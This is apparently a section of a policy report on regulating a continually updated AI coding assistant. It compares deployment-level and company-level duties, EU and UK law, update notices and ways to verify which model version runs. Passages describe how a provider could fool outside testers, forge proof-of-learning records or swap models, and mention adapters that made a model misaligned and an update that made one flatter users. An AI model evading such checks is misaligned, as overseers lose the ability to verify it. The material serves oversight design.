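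## Should the duty fall on the deployment or the company instead of the model?

Suppose a law requires whoever runs the coding assistant to keep serious security flaws to fewer than 2% of coding tasks. If the company replaces the assistant's weights at noon and again at 6 p.m., the duty still applies because it doesn't refer to a particular version. The advantage of a deployment duty is that the drafter doesn't have to decide when a changed system counts as new. Entity-based regulation, which applies to a company and its practices, has the same advantage because companies change much more slowly than their models.

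Under either approach, someone still has to find out whether the assistant stays below 2%, and how well they can do that depends on who owes the duty.

### Three possible holders

- The operator runs the service and decides which version users get. For the coding assistant, this is the company that hosts it.
- The business user puts the service to work in a particular setting. For example, a bank's programmers might use the assistant to write payment software. The EU's AI Act calls this party the deployer.
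- The developer trains the underlying model. It may be the same company as the operator, or one that has never heard of the bank.

Nannini and colleagues point out that when a company builds an agent on someone else's general-purpose model, the AI Act already regulates the model and the agent separately, and a different company may be responsible for each.

The operator is best placed to hold the duty to meet the 2% limit, because it can measure flaws across all users and hold back an update. The bank sees only the code it receives, but only the bank can require a second programmer to review anything that moves money. A developer that isn't also the operator understands best how the model came to behave as it does, but knows less than the other two about what people use it for.

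### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. They think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so the law can examine drugs one at a time. Much of financial law applies to the bank itself, because a badly run bank can quickly make a safe product risky. The comparison with banking seems especially apt for a model that its developer keeps changing after release.

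Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A developer might guard a secret training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it. Or it might own a highly capable agent that has no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that does, which together are more dangerous than either alone. Rules that apply only to models with dangerous abilities also give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

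Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer this only as an illustration, and a legislature could change the amount or count only spending on computing. Either way, a spending trigger avoids a problem that continual learning creates for thresholds based on training compute. If a model learns while people use it, the law might have to count all the computing power used to run it, and the threshold would then cover many ordinary models.

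They don't choose among the duties that would follow, which could range from publishing information to inspections like those at nuclear power plants. Their example of a disclosure duty suits continual learning well. The developer would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, and the tests it had run to look for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model.

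If the coding assistant's company reported every three months, nobody would have to say which update had produced a new model. But the extra disclosures between reports depend on someone making a decision, and nobody makes one when the assistant's refusal rate falls by a hundredth of a percentage point at a time. The last relevant decision was to switch the learning on. A drafter should therefore also require the company to disclose any serious change it discovers, whatever the cause.

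The spending trigger would also miss small companies that sell continual learning, such as the startup Trajectory. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach excludes narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces. They also accept that it would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer to that problem. They are less worried that companies will split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, because courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are few frontier developers to watch.

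### Governing the system, the company, the agent and the cloud

Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, would keep rules on models but add four more layers. They observe that a model can become more capable without any change to its weights, for example when someone gives it better tools or more time to think. The third column below applies their layers to the coding assistant.

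| Layer | What it governs | Example | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Products that people build on a model | The company tests the assistant with all its tools connected | It is hard to pick out the few products that matter from a huge number |
| Entity | A company's structure, policies and safety staff | A safety committee reviews changes to the reward | It copes badly with open weights, may favour established companies and can become box-ticking |
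| Agent | What people delegate to agents, and how agents interact | The assistant has its own ID and can't change a live database | Tests of how agents behave together need to improve |
| Cloud | The data centres where models run | The data-centre company looks into a suspicious surge in computing | Privacy law, confidential workloads and cost may rule it out |

The system layer fits the coding assistant best. Goemans and colleagues give the example of an outside company's coding assistant that is much more capable than the model inside it, and they think that company should take at least some of the responsibility for the product's risks. The cloud layer would add little, because a data-centre company could see that its customer trains a model four times a day but couldn't tell from the amount of computing whether the assistant had learned a new programming language or stopped refusing harmful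 requests.

They say little about continual learning itself. They suggest that monitoring after release could reduce the risks, but say that much depends on how the learning works in practice. They regard entity governance as a foundation for the other layers and don't expect it to be enough alone.

### What if users control the learning?

Wilf-Townsend worries that learning in use shifts control from expert laboratories to less expert users. This worry applies to company-level duties too, because rules on how a company behaves while developing a model may have little effect on what the model becomes later. How serious this problem is depends on where the learning takes place.

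The objection is fairly weak for a hosted service like the coding assistant, because the company runs every update. The company can't predict everything the assistant will learn, but it can measure the result of each update and reject the update if necessary.

Safety duties are harder to assign and meet when each customer has its own adapted copy. If the company keeps a separate copy for each of 500 businesses and updates every copy every six hours, it releases 2,000 versions a day. A short test with 2,000 requests per version would require four million answers a day, which software could probably manage. But giving each copy just one full test a year would keep about 29 testing teams continuously busy. The company also determines only how a copy can learn, while the customer determines what it learns from. A bank that always rewards the fastest solution, for example, may teach its copy to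 skip security checks. It seems reasonable to make the company responsible for limits that every copy must respect, and the customer responsible for the feedback it gives and the work it assigns. The law would also have to specify which company is the operator, since either might fit the description when Trajectory retrains a model for its customer Harvey.

Wilf-Townsend's objection is strongest for weights that anyone can download. The developer cannot see what a private copy learns or stop it. A deployment duty still applies in principle, because somebody is running the copy, and it could work for a hospital or a bank. It would be nearly useless against thousands of individuals running copies on their own computers. The developer would have to meet most of its duties before release, for example by testing how easily a copy picks up harmful behaviour from ordinary feedback. Wilf-Townsend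 expects pressure for rules of this kind, on how developers let their models change, and for continuous monitoring of individual copies, which could seriously invade users' privacy.

### The EU's duties on business users

The EU's AI Act already contains deployment duties for high-risk systems, in *Article 26* (European Commission online edition). Like the Act's other high-risk rules, they don't apply yet. A business that uses a high-risk system must:

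- follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people, with real authority, to oversee the system;
- monitor how the system works, on the basis of those instructions;
- stop using it, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
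- tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them.

None of these duties depends on which version is running. An employer that uses the coding assistant to mark job applicants' tests has the same duties after the thousandth update as on the first day.

In practice, version changes undermine several of the employer's duties under Article 26. The employer monitors the assistant by following instructions that the provider may have written hundreds of updates ago. It must stop using the assistant when it has "reason to consider" that there is a risk, but an employer that never tests the assistant will rarely have such a reason. If an applicant rejected in January complains in August, the employer may lawfully have deleted the logs, and nothing in Article 26 requires the logs to show which version marked the test.

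Ball and Ramakrishnan object more broadly to rules on AI users, because a business usually can't detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training and may even be harmed by it. They also think such rules burden far more people than rules on developers do. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It defined an AI decision so widely that a small business might have needed a written impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Article 26 is narrower, since it covers only high-risk uses, but their objection is still a reason to give business users simple tasks, such as reviewing code and reporting faults, and leave the measurement of risk to the operator.

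### Lifelong responsibility for self-driving vehicles

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out a more complete operating regime. The transport minister may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally" in stated places and conditions. Each authorised vehicle must "at all times" have a self-driving entity, usually a company, with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet this test. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent.

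The Act also allows for a second duty holder. When a vehicle travels with nobody in charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The entity and the operator may be the same company. A person in the driving seat who must be ready to take over generally isn't liable for how the vehicle drives itself. The law therefore moves responsibility away from the user and towards the company that understands the system, which is roughly the reverse of Wilf-Townsend's worry.

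A duty on a company continues through every software update, but it may end if the company goes bankrupt or is sold. The requirement for a sound entity at all times addresses this weakness. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that an entity needs enough money to keep updating the software throughout the vehicle's life. If the coding assistant's company collapsed, someone else would have to take on its duties, or the service would have to close.

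The Act also lets the minister intervene before anyone gets hurt. The minister can suspend an authorisation while investigating a suspicion that the vehicle no longer meets the test, that the entity has missed a requirement, or that the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, such as driving through a red light, even on an empty street.

The regime is unfinished, however, and hasn't yet settled how to handle software changes. In the same document, the government asks the public how the authorities should manage such changes and when they should require a new authorisation. So even this regime may need its own test for a substantial modification, alongside the lifelong duty. The government had not published a response to the consultation when the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. By then, the first working parts of the Act, for passenger services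 such as driverless taxis, had taken effect. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

### Telling users about changes that are allowed

A lawful change to a system can still mislead its users. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) studies cases where an updated system gives a different answer to the same question and its users can't tell why. People learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience an unreliable guide without their knowing.

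Their example is an invented hospital system that recommends whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre or keep monitoring. Its maker retrains it after eight months in use because the hospitals' scanners have new software. Overall accuracy improves slightly and the system stays within its approved limits, so the EU's AI Act requires no new assessment. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations change more often in borderline cases. Four days later, a doctor who hasn't heard about the update follows a recommendation to keep monitoring a patient who should have gone to the specialist centre. The maker can prove that the system complied with the rules and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff, but nobody can show that the doctor knew enough to judge the recommendation.

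Ferrario and Hatherley don't want hospitals to announce every update, since staff would soon ignore the notices. They propose a threshold inside the permitted range. The maker chooses a set of measurements *m*, such as accuracy for different groups of patients, and calculates a distance Δ between their values at deployment (time *t*<sub>0</sub>) and after update *i*. It must tell users about the change if

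Δ(m(t<sub>0</sub>), m(t<sub>i</sub>)) > ε

where ε is a threshold that suits the setting. Doctors would see a short banner on the screen they already use, such as "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour", with details one tap away. Managers would get a summary and auditors the full record. The hospital would acknowledge each notice, so that everyone could later establish who knew what.

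Suppose 1.5% of the coding assistant's code has a serious security flaw, regardless of programming language. After some updates, the rate is 4% for Rust, which accounts for a tenth of the tasks, and 1.2% for everything else. The overall rate has fallen slightly to 1.48%, still under the 2% limit, but a team that writes only in Rust needs to know about the increase. If the company measures Rust separately, the simplest distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes, is 2.5 + 0.3 = 2.8 percentage points, and a threshold of two points would trigger a notice. If it measures only the overall rate, the distance is 0.02 points and the team gets no notice.

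For a system that changes this often, the formula should measure the distance from the version users last heard about. It currently compares each version with the one at deployment, so once a system drifts past the threshold, it stays past it, and every later update requires another notice. In Ferrario and Hatherley's illustration, the third, fourth and fifth updates all trigger one. The coding assistant's users would get four a day. With the change, if the distance grew by 0.1 points with each update, a threshold of two points would produce a notice every 21 updates, or about every five days. That is still frequent, and nobody has tested whether people would read the notices.

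### A deployment clause for the coding assistant

The next clause gives each of the three holders something it can actually do.

> **Illustration 6: a duty on running the assistant**
>
> (1) The assistant must always have a registered operator, which is the company that decides which version users get.
>
> (2) Whichever version is running, the operator must keep serious risks to users and the public acceptably low. In particular, over any 30 days the assistant must (a) refuse at least 97% of clearly harmful requests and (b) introduce a serious security flaw in no more than 2% of coding tasks.
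>
> (3) The operator must have independent reviewers check at least 500 randomly chosen coding tasks a day. It must also investigate complaints and look for dangers not named in (2).
>
> (4) A business that uses the assistant must have a competent person approve the assistant's code before relying on it, report serious faults to the operator within 24 hours, and stop using the assistant if the business has reason to believe further use is dangerous.
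>
> (5) The operator must tell these businesses when the assistant's behaviour has changed since the last notice in a way that could affect how far they should rely on it, even if the change is lawful. Each business must acknowledge the notice.
>
> (6) The regulator may suspend updates, or the whole service, for up to 21 days while it investigates a reasonable suspicion that the operator is breaching (2).
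>
> (7) A company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI must report to the regulator every three months on dangerous abilities and tendencies in its systems. It must report a serious new one within seven days of discovering it, even if the company did not cause it deliberately.

This clause has a statistical advantage over rules about versions. Suppose the true rate of flaws rises to 2.5%. A test on one day's 500 tasks has only about a one-in-five chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the rate is above 2%. A test on thirty days' tasks has a 99% chance. The regulator can combine those days under (2) because the duty concerns the service, but couldn't under a rule about versions, because 120 different versions did the work.

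At 100,000 tasks a day, though, customers would receive about 15,000 extra flawed pieces of code during the 30 days needed for that proof. One very bad version might also barely change the average. If a single update raised the rate to 10% for six hours and the rate was otherwise 1.5%, the 30-day figure would be 1.57%, well within the limit, even though that version would have added roughly 2,100 flaws. The clause should therefore be used alongside a test before each release, as in Illustration 3.

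A breach is much harder to prove when the danger is rare and severe. If the assistant becomes willing to help an expert build malware over a long project, the flaw rate won't change, and there may be no victim for months. Road deaths present a similar problem. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation on safety standards, cites research in which Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that comparison drew on 56.7 million miles of driving. A regulator can't wait for the coding assistant to build up a comparable record. It needs a lesser failure that justifies action before the serious one happens, like the red light on the empty street. Supplying working malware to a tester who posed as an ordinary customer could be such a failure, and would be enough for a suspension under (6).

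The legislature could also punish inadequate monitoring, whether or not harm follows. This works for the 500 daily reviews, because a company either did them or didn't. It works less well for the duty to "look for dangers", which one company might meet with a team of specialists and another with a complaints address. Detailed requirements would reduce that variation, but they also encourage the box-ticking that Goemans and colleagues warn about and miss dangers the drafter didn't foresee. A list of required tests might well have omitted flattery, as OpenAI's own tests did before its April 2025 update, but a general duty to keep serious risks low could at least have applied.

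Britain faces the same choice with its standard for self-driving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". People who took part in research for the government found that phrase somewhat ambiguous. The consultation proposes to make it more specific by listing behaviours that examiners can test: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions. Officials have already adapted the assessment framework that human driving examiners use. A regulator could try something similar for programming, and expect the assistant to test its code, ask before changing a live database and admit when it is unsure. The regulator would have less to draw on, since no country has a century of experience in licensing programmers, and the list would cover only part of what a general-purpose assistant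 can do.

The Automated Vehicles Act sets the broad standard and leaves the detail to a separate statement of safety principles, which the minister can revise. A revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House of Parliament objects. That is quick for legislation, but the coding assistant would receive 160 updates in that time.

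## Which duties can be checked without relying on the developer's word?

Most of the evidence about the coding assistant is on its company's own machines. If a regulator can only ask whether the company complied, a dishonest company has little to fear from any of the clauses above, and an honest one has no good way to show that it was honest. Breaches fall into three grades of proof, depending on who can get at the evidence:

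- **Outsider:** anyone with an ordinary customer's access can detect the breach. For example, a researcher can send the assistant harmful requests and count the refusals.
- **Inspector:** someone with access to the company's records or weights can detect it. For example, an inspector can compare the training code with the deposited version and find that the company changed the reward.
- **Developer only:** nobody outside the company can find out unless someone inside tells them. For example, an engineer may have suspected a serious fault for a week before anyone ordered a rollback, without writing the suspicion down.

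A drafter can make a duty easier to check by requiring the developer to log every update, so that an inspector can check facts that only the developer would otherwise know. But as Ferrario and Hatherley point out, a developer may never have kept usable information about an update, in which case no inspection power will recover it.

### What can an ordinary customer detect?

An outsider can test some outcome limits directly. Suppose a researcher sends the coding assistant 2,000 clearly harmful requests between two updates. If the true refusal rate has fallen to 95%, the test will almost certainly detect, at the usual 5% significance level, that the assistant is below its 97% floor. If the true rate is 96.5%, the test will detect the shortfall only about one time in three. The company might also close the researcher's account for sending such requests, so a statute that relies on outside testing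 should protect people who test in good faith.

A company could also try to recognise testers and give them better answers. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Outside tests of an AI system should likewise come from ordinary accounts and resemble ordinary work.

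Other methods detect whether a model has changed at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a reference model and one from the service under test. They count the positions at which two answers contain the same token and call the average *s*. The distance between the models is then

D = s(reference, reference) + s(service, service) − 2 × s(reference, service)

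If two answers from the same source match in 12 places on average, but answers from different sources match in nine, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the models are identical, the distance should be close to zero. To see whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart.

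In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models by comparing their answers with those of the weights Meta had published. Eleven services gave statistically different answers, and each check cost less than a dollar. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its answers. It also had a better than even chance of detecting one round of training on 1,000 examples of code, although the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

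*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method that uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. The tester sends a service the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary a little even when the model stays the same, partly because the servers process many users' requests together, so the tester averages the results of ten requests from each period and checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

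Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Many of the alterations were tiny.

| Method | Chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 67.0% | $146 |

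Guessing would score 50% in the middle column. Log probabilities could often reveal a single step of training. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and, using a deliberately strict threshold, found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They had already asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't answer and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly.

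The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also set a 16-token minimum output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token version of the test there. A legislature could remove this obstacle by requiring hosted services to return log probabilities to registered testers.

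### When is it useful to know that a model has changed?

These methods are useful when the law requires the coding assistant to stay the same. During normal operation, they would only detect the four daily changes that its company already discloses. Suppose the regulator suspends updates for 21 days. A tester could send ten one-token requests in each six-hour period, which would cost about 24 cents a year at the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, and compare each period with the one before. That makes 84 comparisons. At the 5% level, about four would raise a false alarm even if the company had obeyed, so the tester should divide the allowed false-alarm rate among them, as with repeated release tests.

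The same approach can check a cap of one release a week, since seven changes in a month would be hard to reconcile with that cap. It can also provide some evidence of a rollback. Outsiders who saved answers from the 1 March version can see whether the assistant gives similar answers again after the company says it has restored that version. This check is less conclusive because Illustration 5 requires the company to add later security fixes to a restored version, and a new filter could legitimately change some answers.

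A detected change may be harmless. It could come from new server software, which Chauvin and colleagues' method can't distinguish from new weights. An assistant that starts a few more answers with "Sure" has changed measurably but is no more dangerous. Someone has to test the new version's behaviour to find out whether a change matters.

A result of "no change" offers little reassurance either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of AI models, used model equality testing as a second check on whether customers were getting the model they paid for. It warns that passing doesn't certify an honest service, because the test covers only the sampled answers. Chauvin and colleagues also found that all three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with adapters. In one of their models, a single training step moved the weights about 3,000 times less with an adapter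 than with full training. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, the smallest adapter caused the most misalignment, so a change that is hard to detect from outside may still be dangerous.

### Fingerprints and proofs of which model answered

An inspector with access to files can use a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short number that a standard formula calculates from a file. If one weight in a trillion changes, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The company can send the regulator a snapshot's fingerprint without revealing the weights.

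Suppose the company deposits the fingerprint of its 1 March snapshot before the full test begins. The laboratory calculates the fingerprint of the file it tests, and an inspector does the same in May with the stored copy. If all three match, the company has kept exactly the version that the laboratory tested. Calculating each fingerprint would take about 17 minutes for a two-terabyte snapshot at two gigabytes a second.

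A fingerprint of a model file doesn't show which version users are getting, because the company could keep the tested file in storage and run another. The method in *In-Cell Learning* also lets a model's weights change in use while its released file stays the same. The law should therefore require fingerprints of the weights in use and of the instructions, memories and filters around them.

To connect a fingerprint to an answer, the company must prove that the fingerprinted model produced that answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for producing such proofs. A provider first commits to one model, much as it would by depositing a fingerprint, and can then prove mathematically that a given response came from that model. Anthropic suggests that these proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI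 development.

Proving every answer would currently be far too expensive. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. But a regulator could ask for proofs of a few answers, chosen at random after users have received them. If it chose one in 10,000, the proofs would add less than 1% to the company's computing costs. For the coding assistant's 100,000 daily tasks, that means ten proofs a day. If the company secretly used another model for 1% of tasks, the regulator would have a 95% chance of catching it within 30 days.

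These proofs would have to refer to a new commitment after every six-hourly update. They also would not show that a model is safe, since a company can prove that a dangerous model wrote a dangerous answer.

### Update logs and proofs of training

A company could rewrite its update records after an accident. To make this detectable, each entry in the log can include the fingerprint of everything before it:

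h<sub>k</sub> = H(h<sub>k−1</sub>, entry<sub>k</sub>)

Here H is the formula for the fingerprint and h<sub>k</sub> is the fingerprint after entry *k*. If the company sends the regulator the latest fingerprint every evening, any later change to update 500 would change every fingerprint after it, and those would no longer match the regulator's copies. The company could still rewrite the current day's four entries before sending that evening's fingerprint.

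The chain shows that nobody has altered an entry since it was deposited, but the company could have written a false entry or left out an update. Outside testing can help find omissions. If testers detect five changes in a day and the log lists four, the inspector can investigate the discrepancy, although the fifth change may turn out to be new server software rather than an omitted update.

For a licensed learning procedure, the inspector also needs to know whether the stated code and feedback produced the new weights. The direct way to check is to rerun the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that a developer save intermediate versions and its data order during training, so that a checker can repeat selected stretches and compare the results. Two runs on different chips rarely produce identical numbers, so the checker has to tolerate small differences.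 Rui Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed how to exploit this tolerance to forge acceptable records with less computation than the original training required.

An inspector could pick a random sample of the coding assistant's updates to be rerun. Rerunning one in 20, or 73 a year, would add 5% to the computing power used for updates. If the company had departed from its procedure in ten of the year's 1,460 updates, a sample of that size would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Rerunning one in five would raise the chance to 89%.

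A successful rerun shows that this data and code produce these weights, within the tolerance. The data could still be false, for instance if the company invented favourable user sessions or removed awkward ones before the log began. The inspector could ask a random sample of customers whether their recorded sessions are genuine, but this would require access to private code and conversations. The check would find invented sessions but miss removed ones unless customers kept their own records.

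### What can regulators demand under current law?

The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from a provider. If these aren't enough, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Access can be through the provider's interface or by other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets the office request corrective measures, including withdrawal of the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it also applies to a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information.

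These powers cover much of the evidence for the inspector grade, but only if it still exists. Suppose the AI Office suspects on 1 March that the coding assistant has become dangerous and gets access on 1 April. The assistant has changed 124 times between those dates. Unless a separate rule required snapshots and logs, the company may have lawfully deleted the version that caused concern.

When the other rules for high-risk systems take effect, national authorities will be able to obtain documents, datasets and, under stricter conditions, source code. Independent assessors will also be able to access a trained model's parameters as a last resort, but not where the company assesses itself.

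California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. The state can therefore enforce a company's promises, but the law gives it no general right to enter the company and inspect weights.

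SB 53 also offers some help when only the developer knows about a breach. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These measures only help if an employee notices a problem, and a slow decline in the system's refusals may go unnoticed.

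According to Singer and colleagues in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, the idea behind SB 53 is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what they say. They think the law is a first step, and that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating AI and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

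The clearest accusation under SB 53 so far came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026, Fortune reported its allegation that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work on its own for long periods.

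The group could make its case because OpenAI had published its framework and a safety report on the named model. Nobody could make a similar case about one of the coding assistant's six-hourly updates if the company published nothing about it. As of early December 2026, California did not appear to have brought a public enforcement case under SB 53, and the AI Office did not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

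### Auditors under the White House accord

The American companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September also voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against.

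Companies interpret the promise differently. Anthropic says it gives a team from the testing organisation METR access similar to an employee's. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and thinks the agreements may satisfy the accord. But he argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

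An auditor also needs a claim that can be disproved. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that discussion of verification is ahead of the science, because AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. This is a serious problem for a broad duty to keep risks low. It is much less serious for a duty to refuse 97% of the requests in a specified test, though a company could meet that threshold and still have an unsafe product.

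How far readers can rely on an audit depends on what the auditor saw and for how long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to make this clear, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A system that changes every six hours is a good candidate for continuous verification.

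### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's recent work shows what an outside group with good access can and can't achieve without legal powers. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to examine how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was contributing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment other than free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

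Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company gave METR more access than METR expected, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR neither requested nor received direct access to those models, so it relied on the company's measurements and staff.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is a combined benchmark score, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was.

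Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the information was commercially sensitive.

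METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. A statute should give every inspector that right, because it stops a company from presenting a heavily edited report as complete. But for most of the key evidence, the public now relies on METR's word instead of the developer's. That is an improvement, since METR has less reason to flatter Anthropic, but people still can't judge that evidence for themselves.

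The best argument for inspection comes from a second document that METR published on the same day. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two and treated a figure above two as plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No outsider could have found this difference in wording from the public report alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

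The arrangement also depended on Anthropic's consent. The company could refuse individual requests, and partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An inspector with statutory powers would have neither problem, and could show the full evidence to the regulator while keeping trade secrets from competitors.

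The coding assistant would also change more than 300 times in those eleven weeks, so a conclusion about the behaviour of one version would be out of date long before publication. An inspector could still reach a useful conclusion about the assistant's learning procedure or its monitoring, because those change slowly.

### The five options compared

The table grades each option for a hosted system like the coding assistant.

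| Option | What counts as a breach | Who holds the evidence | Grade of proof | Power the regulator needs | Easiest way to evade the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change envelope | A change outside the list, or a version that misses an outcome limit | The company has the training records; users see the behaviour | Inspector for the list; outsider for limits on common behaviour | Access to training records, and protection for outside testers | Describe the permitted changes so broadly that almost anything fits |
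| Licensed learning procedure | A departure from the deposited procedure, or release of a version that failed its test | The company has the code and feedback; the laboratory has the test results | Inspector | The right to copy code and data and rerun chosen updates | Alter the feedback before the log begins |
| Update cap | Too many releases, or too much drift from the tested snapshot | Users can see changes; the company has both versions | Outsider for frequency; inspector for drift | Deposited fingerprints, and the output probabilities of both versions | Save up learning for one large release |
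| Rollback duty | No usable snapshot, or a late or partial restoration | The company | Inspector for the snapshots; developer only for some delays | Unannounced rehearsals, and the power to order a restoration | Avoid concluding that there is a fault |
| Deployment or company duty | Too much harm in use, or inadequate monitoring | The operator, with some evidence held by business users | Outsider for common faults; inspector for monitoring; developer only for some undisclosed dangers | Independent sampling of real tasks, access to internal reports, and whistleblower protection | Look for dangers half-heartedly |

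The envelope has two grades because it takes two forms. Checking whether an update was ordinary retraining or something else requires the company's records, but anyone can measure refusals, though the results may not hold after the next update.

A procedure licence depends on inspection throughout, because two different procedures can produce assistants that behave alike. Rerunning updates makes the inspection useful, although the data could still be false. The separate laboratory in Illustration 3 provides better evidence about the release test than about the training, as long as fingerprints or proofs show that users receive the version the laboratory passed.

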